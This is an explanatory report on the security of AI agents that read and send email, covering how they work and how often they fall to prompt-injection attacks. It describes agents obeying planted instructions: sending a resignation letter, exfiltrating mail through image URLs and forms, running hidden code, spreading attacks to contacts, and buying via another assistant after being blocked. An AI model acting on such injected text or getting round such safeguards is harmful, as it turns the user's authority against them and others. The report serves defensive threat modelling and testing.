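# Releasing AI agents that send email and act for users before they resist simple attacks

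## How an agent that sends email can be turned by what it reads

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a user's goal, using tools that a developer has connected it to. These tools may let it open a mailbox, send messages, fill in web forms, buy things or run programs. According to a market overview by the Japanese technology site @IT, Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all offered such agents to the public by the autumn of 2026, and people could try Meta's for free.

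An attacker can put instructions in an email or a web page and wait for an agent to read them. Sometimes the agent follows those instructions instead of its user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and developers do not claim to have solved it. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anyone deciding whether to release such an agent therefore has to do so while it is still vulnerable.

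### The model, its tools and the loop

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and adding it to the end of the text so far. The stretch of text it can take in at one time is its context window. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only the information in that window.

A language model cannot send an email on its own. It can only emit text, and another process has to act on any instructions in that text, as OpenAI explained in *ChatGPT plugins*, its announcement of an early feature that connected its chatbot to outside services. That process is ordinary software. At the start of the context window, the developer describes what each available tool does and what details it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in the agreed format, such as "send an email to this address with this subject and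 this body". This structured request is a tool call. The developer's code then runs the tool and returns the result, as Anthropic explains in *Computer use (beta)*, a guide for developers.

The result then goes into the context window, and the model runs again over the longer sequence. Suppose a user asks for a summary of her unread mail. The software combines the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and the model produces a call to read the inbox. The software fetches five messages and adds their full text to the sequence. Nobody scripts the order of the steps, so on the next pass the model may request an attachment, look up a sender in the address book, or write the summary and stop.

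Products differ mainly in the tools they put inside this loop. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) listed a visual browser, a text-only browser, a terminal for running commands and connections to services such as Gmail, and said the model chooses which to use. Some agents work from screenshots. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* described a version of its model Claude that looks at a screenshot, counts the pixels to the place where the cursor should go, and clicks or types there. Here too, whatever is on the screen becomes part of what the model reads.

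### The resignation letter

In December 2025 OpenAI published a demonstration of what can go wrong with Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Atlas's agent mode could click and type in the user's own browser much as the user would.

In the demonstration, the attacker controls only an email in the user's inbox, which contains instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and treats its instructions as authoritative. It sends the resignation letter to the chief executive and never writes the out-of-office reply.

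This happened in a test. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to look for such weaknesses found the attack, and the company used it to harden Atlas. The demonstration shows that an agent on the market could fail this way, but OpenAI did not say how often the attack worked, so the likelihood of the failure is unknown.

The user doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. In the same post, OpenAI advises people to give agents specific tasks rather than broad ones, such as reviewing their email and doing whatever is needed. A request for an out-of-office reply is about as specific as a request gets. OpenAI does say that narrow instructions make attacks harder without removing the risk, and its own example supports this.

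### Why the email could give orders

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the email as one sequence of tokens. A person would see at once that the first two come from people entitled to give orders and the third comes from a stranger, but nothing in the model enforces that difference. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this point central to his argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He wrote that under the hood there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token. His example is a recruitment tool that asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. If a candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, the model may treat it as a command, though it should be treated as data.

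Databases once had a problem that looks very similar. A website that searches for a customer by name sends its database a command in a language called SQL. If the site's code builds that command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor can type text that ends the name and begins a second command, which the database will also run. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query. The code sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately, so the database treats the name only as a value and won't run it as a command, however it is worded.

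The software developer Simon Willison saw the parallel immediately and hoped for the same fix. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), he wished for a model that would accept instructions through one channel and the material to work on through another. A reader told him that one of OpenAI's models already had separate fields for the two, and that attacks through the second field still worked. Presumably the model still treated both as text to continue. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the post saying that the fix now looked extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

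Developers have tried to make models distinguish instructions from data by training them to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over anything in a document, marking the untrusted parts of the sequence, and running detectors that look for attacks. David C accepts that these measures can make a successful attack less likely, but he objects to treating them as a fix like the one parameterised queries gave databases. He instead suggests an older comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program with more authority than the person talking to it, who tricks it into using that authority for him. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that somebody will confuse it and limit what can happen as a result. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he thinks the system may be a bad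 place to use a language model.

OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection with scams and social engineering, which nobody expects to eliminate but which people keep to a tolerable level. The comparison is partly fair, since human assistants also fall for forged emails. But it understates the risk from agents in one respect, because wording that works against one copy of a model has a fair chance of working against every other customer's copy, whereas a forged email that fools one human assistant may not fool the next. OpenAI and David C agree that some risk will remain, but they disagree about how far a developer can rely on making attacks rarer. The decision to release an agent depends a good deal on which of them is right.

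### Prompt injection and jailbreaks, simple and adaptive attacks

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, partly because the two use similar wording tricks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is someone who may never have used the product. OpenAI's definition in *Understanding prompt injections* specifies that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model.

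Older sources use the term "prompt injection" more loosely. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that first worked out the danger to users, counts malicious users among those who carry out prompt injection. It calls the injection "indirect" when the attacker plants text where the model will later retrieve it. The attacker can put the text on a web page or in a code library, send it by email, or trick the user into pasting it in. OpenAI's list of places where an agent may encounter such text includes calendar invitations, shared documents and social media posts.

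A model that refuses its user's harmful requests in tests may still obey a stranger's email. When Greshake and colleagues tested Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023, it ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but text that its filter would normally have caught got through when it came from a web page. Bing Chat has changed a great deal since, but developers can still make the mistake of checking only what the user types and not what the agent fetches.

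Attacks also differ in how much work they take. A simple attack needs no special access or skill, since the attacker just copies a known template into an email and sends it. Greshake and colleagues noted that prompt injection requires less technical ability, money and knowledge of the target than earlier attacks on machine learning systems. In an adaptive attack, the attacker watches how the target and its defences respond, revises the wording and tries again.

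In September 2022, after the researcher Riley Goodside posted the first widely noticed examples of these attacks, people suggested warning the model about trickery, putting the untrusted text in quotation marks, or asking a model to check for signs of an attack. Willison collected a counterexample to each suggestion, and each counterexample was little more than a change of wording. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

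Anyone with an email account can exploit a product that gives way to a simple attack. Resisting a simple attack is much weaker evidence of safety than failing is of vulnerability, because a real attacker can read about the defence and try a different attack. OpenAI's resignation letter demonstration used an adaptive attack. Its automated attacker could try an attack in simulation, read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders never see, and improve the attack before using it. The demonstration is therefore better evidence of what a determined attacker might manage than of what a pasted template would do.

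### What changes when the model can act

When a chatbot follows an instruction planted in text it reads, it produces a bad answer, and the person reading that answer may notice. @IT describes how people used to ask a chatbot to write a reply, copy the text into Gmail and press the send button themselves. Those manual steps worked as a safety check, though nobody designed them as one. An agent that reads the inbox, writes the reply and sends it has no such check unless the developer adds one.

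The agent also acts with its user's authority. The resignation letter came from the employee's own account, so the chief executive had no reason to doubt it. The same authority lets an agent misdirect payments. In *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*, CNA reported on a test by Heng Chuansong, a researcher at the security company Cloudsine, whose team gave an agent an invoice to process in a simulated bank. The agent followed instructions in the invoice that a human reader could not see and redirected the money, although the team had not considered the system especially vulnerable. A single account of a simulated test, without a success rate, is weak evidence. But it is consistent with David C's advice that designers imagine the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools and treat that as the possible damage from a successful injection.

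Many of these actions are difficult or impossible to undo. An employee can explain away a resignation letter, but no one can take back data that a stranger has read. In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that ChatGPT with plugins could visit a web page, then fetch the user's latest email and pass its contents to an outsider. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working proof he had seen of an attack on plugins that led to exfiltration, the movement of private data to a place the attacker can read.

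An attack can also harm people other than the user who signed up for the agent. Greshake and colleagues built a mock email agent that could read messages, consult the user's address book and send mail. One planted email made it forward the attack to the user's contacts, where other people's agents could read it in turn and spread it like a computer worm. In another demonstration, the model stored part of an attack in its long-term memory. When the researchers reset the agent and asked it to recall the earlier conversation, it was compromised again. These tests used prepared content rather than real mailboxes, and the paper gives worked examples but no success rates. Still, the examples show how an attack could reach contacts who had accepted no terms of service and seen no warning.

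Developers cannot simply remove an agent's powers, because it needs them to do its work. It cannot schedule anything, for example, without seeing a calendar. OpenAI did withhold some powers from the agent in Atlas, which could not run code in the browser or download files, and it trained ChatGPT agent to ask before actions such as purchases. Each limit makes the agent a little less useful or convenient but reduces what it can do if deceived.

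### From the first warnings to always-on agents

The warnings came before most of the products. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, and Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form in February 2023, using mock applications built before comparable products reached the public. OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. Its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injections and send fraudulent email, and by July WinBuzzer was relaying similar warnings from outside researchers in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Plugins Pose Security and Privacy Risks* (2023). Anthropic released computer use on 22 October 2024, and Willison described how it worked the same day in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024). OpenAI released Operator, a browser agent that it called its first "agent", in January 2025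 (Willison, 2025). It released ChatGPT agent on 17 July and Atlas on 21 October. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI scheduled Atlas's shutdown for 9 August 2026 and moved its agent functions into ChatGPT and Codex. The newest products are always-on agents, which keep working on their own remote computers when the user is away. Meta launched one, Muse, in North America in September 2026. On 29 September OpenAI unveiled its "dots", each of which has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, as Keverenge reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026).

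An always-on agent reads some material without being asked to at the time. OpenAI has made some allowance for this in its always-on agents, called Dots. Digital Trends reports in *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) that a dot does its background research between assignments through read-only connections, so it cannot send messages or take other action without permission.

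OpenAI first offered plugins to people on a waiting list and Operator to subscribers paying $200 a month. Dots began with the Pro and Business Premium plans, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. Starting with a small group limits how many users an attack can reach through the product, but it doesn't protect the people who receive the agent's email.

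Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he wanted to be confident he could secure this kind of software before committing to ship any. OpenAI set itself a lower bar with Atlas, telling customers on launch day that its safeguards "will not stop every attack" (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). Two months later, the company's remarks on the permanence of the problem led Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, to ask whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web. If Willison's confidence is out of reach for now and a launch-day warning seems too little, there must be some standard in between. It would have to settle what a developer must show before offering such an agent, and to whom the developer should offer it.

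## Listing what the agent can read, reach and do

Before developers can show that an agent is fit to release, they have to know what it could do if somebody deceived it. A release review therefore starts with a list of every source of text that can reach the model, the data the agent can look up, the actions it can take, and every route by which information can leave.

The ways data can leave are the hardest part to list, because some of them don't look like actions. Sending email is an obvious one for an email agent, but the window showing the agent's answers may also load an image from a web address, and that address can carry data to whoever runs the server. Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that any tool able to make a web request can pass on stolen information, even if it only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

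Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, a security company, to audit its AI browser, Comet, before launch. The reviewers guided their attacks with a threat model, an account of what is worth protecting and how an attacker might reach it. Four of their techniques could extract private information from a user's Gmail (*Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, 2026).

The list is long for a general-purpose agent. *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a rating of the Manus agent by the security vendor Adversa AI, identifies entry points that include web, desktop and mobile apps, messaging, automations triggered by incoming email, a programming interface and a browser extension. Manus also connects to outside services such as GitHub and the payment company Stripe. Access to a phone's notifications belongs on such a list too, because Meta's Muse can read messages through it.

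If the only entry in the data column is "can read email", it understates what the agent can reach, because a mailbox also contains sign-in links. An attacker who can read those links may be able to get into other accounts. Cyber Security News (2026) described research by the security company Zenity in which an emailed sign-in link could give an attacker the victim's Claude.ai account, along with any services connected to it.

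Reviewers can also miss actions an agent can take. In another Zenity test, which Gulf News reported in *WhatsApp warning*, OpenAI's safeguards stopped the Atlas browser agent from completing a purchase on Amazon. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. A reviewer who had listed Atlas as unable to buy things would have been wrong, because it could ask another agent to buy them.

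### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some combinations of access and abilities are dangerous, and a long inventory doesn't show which ones. Willison's "lethal trifecta" of June 2025 is one such combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into fetching the private data and sending it to the attacker. An inbox is private and anyone can write to it, so an email agent already has the first two and needs only a way to send data out to have all three.

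TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* cites a consumer survey by Menlo in which 36% had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers and 20% to financial accounts.

Meta published a broader rule on 31 October 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until research allows developers to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

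- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something, such as deleting a file or placing an order.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session with an empty context window, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

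Meta describes a hypothetical email assistant that an attacker tries to hijack with a spam message. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it somewhere without sensitive data, or restrict it to sending mail either to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first two options would make the assistant much less useful, since people want help with mail from strangers and with their real inboxes. Developers will therefore mostly have to rely on restricting what it sends.

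The properties can also change during a task. Meta's example is an agent that searches the internet without access to internal systems, then gains that access but loses its ability to communicate, and cannot switch back. A reviewer therefore has to record which powers the agent has and which of them it has at the same time.

Both rules cover data theft, but the trifecta covers nothing else. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called this its one problem, since a deceived agent can do worse things than leak data, and he praised Meta for adding changes of state. He told people who connect tools themselves never to combine all three properties, while Meta, writing for developers, permits the combination under supervision.

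How safe that permission is depends on how well the supervision works. Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to background processes, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Always-on agents, including Meta's own Muse, do much of their work in the background.

### The objection about acting without private data

Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected to one pair, arguing that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even if it never accesses private data. He added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

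Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely only with systems that don't matter to its user's security, such as those in a tightly closed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers the objection by making B very broad, which leaves the reviewer to decide which systems count as sensitive. Zenity's tests of Atlas show how easily a reviewer could get this wrong. The researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and the attacker controlled only the newsletter's web page. Atlas opened the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and asked every contact to sign up too. The attack could do harm without stealing any private data, so a reviewer who read B as "private data" might have passed the agent. On Ayzenberg's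 reading, a logged-in messaging account surely counts as sensitive, and the agent had all three properties.

Gulf News gives no success rate for the test, and OpenAI says it strengthened Atlas after Zenity reported its findings in January 2026. The example still supports a stricter inventory, in which any account that can act in the user's name counts under B. Even then, the rule barely covers the people who received the messages. Ayzenberg defines the systems that matter by their effect on the user, and Meta lists spreading spam among the threats that its rule doesn't address.

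### One mail assistant at four levels

The table applies Meta's three properties to a mail assistant that reads its user's whole inbox. As David C advises, the outcomes are based on the worst case, in which an attacker can send the user an email and the model obeys it.

| What the assistant does | Properties present | Worst plausible outcome | Control required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only summarises | A and B. Also C if its answers can load images or show live links, or if it can open web pages | The user acts on a false summary. If there is an exit, the attacker reads her mail | Block automatic image loading, links written by the model and web requests. Show the original message beside the summary |
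| Drafts replies | A and B. C when the user presses send | The user sends a stranger private details from other messages, or sends a customer false bank details | The controls above. The app chooses the recipient from the conversation, and the user sees the whole draft |
| Sends to known contacts | A, B and a restricted form of C | A damaging message goes out in the user's name, or the attack spreads to her contacts | The controls on images, links and web requests. A contact list the model can't edit, an hourly cap, and approval for messages the user didn't ask for |
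| Sends to anyone | A, B and C | The attacker receives the contents of the mailbox, and strangers receive fraud from a real person's account | The controls on images, links and web requests. Approval of every message, or a session with no untrusted content, plus an hourly cap |

An assistant that only drafts email can still leak private information, even though a person sends each message. When an attacker wrote the email being answered, the reply goes to the attacker. If the assistant has included details from the user's other messages, the only remaining defence is for the user to notice them before sending.

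Meta's rule seems too generous to agents that can send only to known contacts. It treats an agent that can write only to trusted recipients as having just A and B, because the attacker can't receive the stolen data. But the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration went to the user's chief executive, who would be among the user's contacts, so the restriction would not have stopped it. The restriction's protection against leaks also depends on how the software defines a contact. If it counts everyone the user has ever answered, an attacker can get onto the list with one harmless exchange.

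An assistant that can email anyone can do damage even without access to a mailbox of confidential messages. The security company PromptArmor built a sales assistant with OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool for people who don't write code, and connected it to customer records. The attacker controlled one submission to a public enquiry form, a source that a reviewer who asked only about incoming email would have missed. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* reports that the assistant emailed customers' data to the attacker.

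Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the contact list and the cap, because a deceived model can ignore any limit that exists only in its instructions.

### Three products whose lists had gaps

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's mail and files, would have been in the first row of the table. It could not send email by itself, but in January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a way to get confidential data out of it. The vulnerability, which they named EchoLeak, is listed publicly as CVE-2025-32711.

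*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot that began with one email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot put confidential material into the address of an image in its answer. The app loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft had a detector for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links, and a list of approved addresses from which the app could load images, but the attack got past all three. Microsoft had overlooked that a Teams service on the approved list would fetch material from other addresses on request, so its own server sent the data out.

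Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to do anything. There was no evidence that anyone had used the attack against them. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft began stripping some links and embedded images from outside content, and reportedly gave customers ways to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Using these restrictions makes Copilot less useful, since it may ignore relevant mail.

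Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. Since specialists can differ this much over a documented flaw, someone else should check a developer's own estimate of the worst outcome.

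*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot vulnerability, found in February 2024, in which a planted email led Copilot to collect sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in July 2024, but six months later Aim Security had an attack that needed no click.

Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, had a very similar gap. PromptArmor found that when a user asked for a summary of recent mail, an attacker's email could make the assistant leak other messages, even if the user hadn't opened the attacker's email. One answer leaked the full text of several sensitive messages, and an answer in another test leaked parts of more than 40. Superhuman restricted the addresses from which its app could load images, but it allowed a Google address that also hosts forms, and anyone can create a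 form there and read what is submitted.

The assistant's web search was a second way for private data to leave, because it could open any address, including one the model had composed from that data. Meta's rule includes a control for this in its example of a hypothetical travel assistant, which may open only addresses that trusted sources have returned and none that it has constructed itself.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* dates each step of the repair. PromptArmor reported the problem to Superhuman on the evening of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first patch on Tuesday. It released more patches on 18 December, and again on 11 January 2026 after PromptArmor reported further findings. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, so it has an interest in finding such vulnerabilities, but it warmly praised Superhuman's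 response.

The same researchers also found insecure image loading in two related products, and the difference between them supports the trifecta. Grammarly's writing agent seemed to handle only the user's current document and questions, so it would seldom process private and untrusted material together. Superhuman Go read web pages and connected to mail, payment and other services, and PromptArmor extracted financial data from it through a review planted on a website.

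This kind of gap existed in 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard could load images only from Google's own addresses, but outsiders could run their own programs on one of them, as Willison explained in *Hacking Google Bard*. In April 2026, PromptArmor again reported that data could leave through a Google Form, this time from OpenAI's Codex, in *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data*. OpenAI has since closed that route. Developers seem to approve an address because they trust the company that owns it, but for an inventory, it matters who else can publish or collect data there.

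An agent can also send data out by routes the customer can't monitor. In an attack called ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's research agent read a planted email and sent inbox data to the attacker from OpenAI's servers. A company watching its own computers and network might have seen no sign of the attack, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, and no victims are known.

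Willison observed in June 2025 that vendors usually fix such leaks by blocking the route the data took out. This stops the current attack, but the model still follows the planted text, so an attacker can try again through any route the vendor hasn't found and blocked.

In the third case, the overlooked route was incoming email. Manus can read a user's Gmail and run programs on a remote computer. Researchers at Salt Labs emailed it hidden instructions. Manus warned the user about them, but the researchers noticed that it had begun to follow them before a safety mechanism interrupted it. They then disguised a small piece of code in an unusual encoding. Manus decoded and ran the code, and warned the user only afterwards.

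An inventory might well have listed "reads email" and "runs code" separately and missed that text in a stranger's email could end up running as code. Salt Labs tested the flaw with a basic, harmless statement, so the experiment proves that outsiders could run code on the agent's machine but doesn't show what they could have taken from it. TechRadar reported in October 2026 that the researchers had disclosed the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and said it had been fixed. Embrace The Red's earlier *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes another capability that a reviewer could easily overlook. Planted text got Manus to open part of its own machine to the internet, using a built-in tool that didn't require anyone's permission.

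### What a user could do to other people

Besides the list for attacks on the user, a release review needs a second list for a user who jailbreaks the agent and uses it against other people. Meta's rule doesn't cover the help an agent may give to attackers. Researchers test for this danger separately. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024), which *AgentRedBench* (2026) cites, is a benchmark of how harmful agents can be.

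Most of the controls in the table fail against such a user. He will approve every message, since he wants it sent, and he can add his targets to the contact list. The private data in the mailbox is his own. The risk then depends mainly on how much work the agent saves him.

A chatbot can already write a convincing first email for a fraud. An agent with a browser and a mailbox could also find out whom a company pays, write to its accounts department, and keep up the correspondence until somebody changes the bank details. A harasser could have an always-on agent write to one person day and night, from new accounts if it can open them. An agent could also deceive people in bulk by looking up thousands of them and sending each a different letter, which would make the letters harder to catch with filters that search for identical copies. These examples are inferences from what agents can do and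 don't show how often people misuse them.

The second list therefore records how many people the agent can contact in an hour, whether it can open accounts, whether it can write under a name other than its user's, and how long it will run unattended. The first safeguard is the model's training to refuse abusive requests, but a jailbreak gets round it. The developer can also let the agent send only from the user's verified account, keep records that would identify an abuser, and suspend that person. The assistant that writes to anyone needs all of these safeguards, but the summarising assistant needs very few because it can't contact anyone.

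Both lists should include a cap on the number of recipients. In Zenity's WhatsApp test, the bulk messages came from the account of a user who had only wanted a newsletter. Ordinary software can stop such a mailing after the first few messages without working out whether the user or a stranger's web page ordered it.

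## Testing whether attacks succeed before release

An inventory shows what a deceived agent could do, but not how easily an attacker can deceive it. Developers test this by attacking the agent themselves or inviting others to, and they usually report an attack success rate. These rates are easy to misread. Published figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 include 0.5%, 1.4%, 4.7%, 35% and 63%, and all may be correct because the testers counted different things and attacked different setups.

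### Counting attempts and scenarios

In each test scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the tester plants an attack with its own goal in material the agent will read. AgentDojo, a test framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, has scenarios in four simulated settings, including an office and a bank. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, added more damaging attack goals to AgentDojo, as described in its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. One goal is to make the agent send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet.

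The simplest measure of attack success is the percentage of attempts that succeed. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, calculated this rate for a public attack competition, where it ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another measure is the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. In the same competition, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, but needed about 12,000 attempts to do it. Further attempts can only raise the rate per scenario, so it means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

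The rate within k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls this Success@N. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security company Gray Swan found that strong attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. For an email agent, the rate per attempt covers only a single message, so the rate within k attempts better describes the risk from an attacker who keeps sending them.

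The reported success rate also depends on what the testers counted as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack without submitting it for judging, and Dziemian and colleagues counted those tries too. Counting only submissions would have made the overall rate about four times as high.

The security benchmark *DUMA-Bench* (2026) uses similar notation, pass^k, for the chance that all k trials succeed rather than the chance that at least one does. If an attack works half the time, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success but a 6% chance of all succeeding.

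### Counting a success

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the tester looks only at the model's next turn. An attack succeeds if the model requests the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the intended details, whether or not harm follows. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) has a stricter rule. The researchers ran each attack 50 times on fresh machines and read every transcript. When the attacker's goal was to plant a backdoor in a company's code, a run counted only if the agent changed the code and pushed the change to the company's internal repository.

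Counting tool calls overstates the harm from an email agent if ordinary software would have blocked the message or the user would have refused to approve it. The count can also miss harm when the agent reaches the attacker's goal with a tool that isn't being counted, or when the attack falsifies a summary, which requires no tool call.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for browser agents, checks the agent's final answer, changes to the simulated system, or both, depending on the attacker's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, an automated attacker that could revise its attacks achieved 41% of the goals that concerned only the agent's answer and 8% of the goals that required a change to the system. Against GPT-5.5, it achieved 81% and 29%. A developer who reported only the system changes would make both models look much safer than they are for a user who relies on their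 answers.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also didn't give it away. The published success rates are therefore lower than the rates at which agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its published rate of 8.5%.

An average success rate across many attack goals also hides which goals succeed. CAISI tried five, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and the average success rate was 57%. Some goals succeeded much more often and others much less, so CAISI advises testers to look at each one separately. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.2 running in OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, succeeded 65% of the time overall, but attacks that replaced the recipient of an email succeeded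 88% of the time.

### Testing the whole product

Customers use a model inside a product that may include detectors, limits on tools and requests for approval, and these can greatly change how often attacks succeed. Anthropic reported that when its own attacker targeted Opus 4.5 in a browser, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with the company's improved safeguards. These rates are per attack, but the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and an attacker who uses all 100 may be considerably more likely to succeed.

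Safeguards can be less effective against repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed. A buyer could learn almost nothing from the coding result about an agent that works in a browser. The software that connects a model to its tools also makes some difference. In the DTap tests, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 9.5% of the time in Anthropic's own framework and 12.5% in OpenClaw.

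Developers should base a launch decision on tests of the version that customers will get. The attack success rate for the model without the detector is still worth publishing, because it gives some idea of what happens when the detector misses an attack.

### Measuring usefulness at the same time

An agent that ignores all email would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless, so testers also measure how often the agent completes its user's ordinary tasks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* separates the agent's task success rate without an attack from its task success rate during one. The second figure matters because an agent can resist an attack and still abandon the user's work.

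Sometimes an agent resists attacks because it isn't very capable. In the DTap tests, attacks on OSS-120B, an open model, succeeded 30.9% of the time, about half the rate for GPT-5.2. This was partly because OSS-120B could not take in enough text and missed some of the attacks. A larger context window might make it both more useful and easier to attack.

Detectors have a different drawback, which is that they raise false alarms. Chen and colleagues paired each attacked web page with a copy that left out the attack. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score of the general-purpose models at classifying the pages, but it wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the harmless copies. At that rate, an agent that read 50 harmless pages in a day would stop or warn its user roughly seven times. Small detectors that the researchers trained for the task raised false alarms on only 1% to 7% of pages, depending on the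 page format.

A good detection score doesn't show that an agent will resist attacks. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an attack during a task, the same model recognised the attack when asked separately whether the page contained one. Testers therefore have to give the agent real work and watch what it does.

### What a small rate means for many attempts and many users

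If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, that chance is about 5% within ten attempts and 39% within 100. At 8.5% per attempt, it is about 59% within ten.

A small success rate also matters when an attacker tries each person only once. If 10 million users each receive one attack and 0.5% of the attacks work, the expected number of successes is 50,000. That average is the same whether or not the attacks succeed independently of one another, but the chance of a result far above or below it depends on how correlated they are.

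Real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula's predictions with measured results.

| Test | Success on first attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| The Decoder: Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Chen and colleagues: Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
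| Chen and colleagues: GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |

The formula overestimates the risk when scenarios differ in difficulty. If an attack always works in half the scenarios and never works in the others, its average success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after 1,000. When CAISI repeated the same five attacks, the success rate rose much less than the formula predicts.

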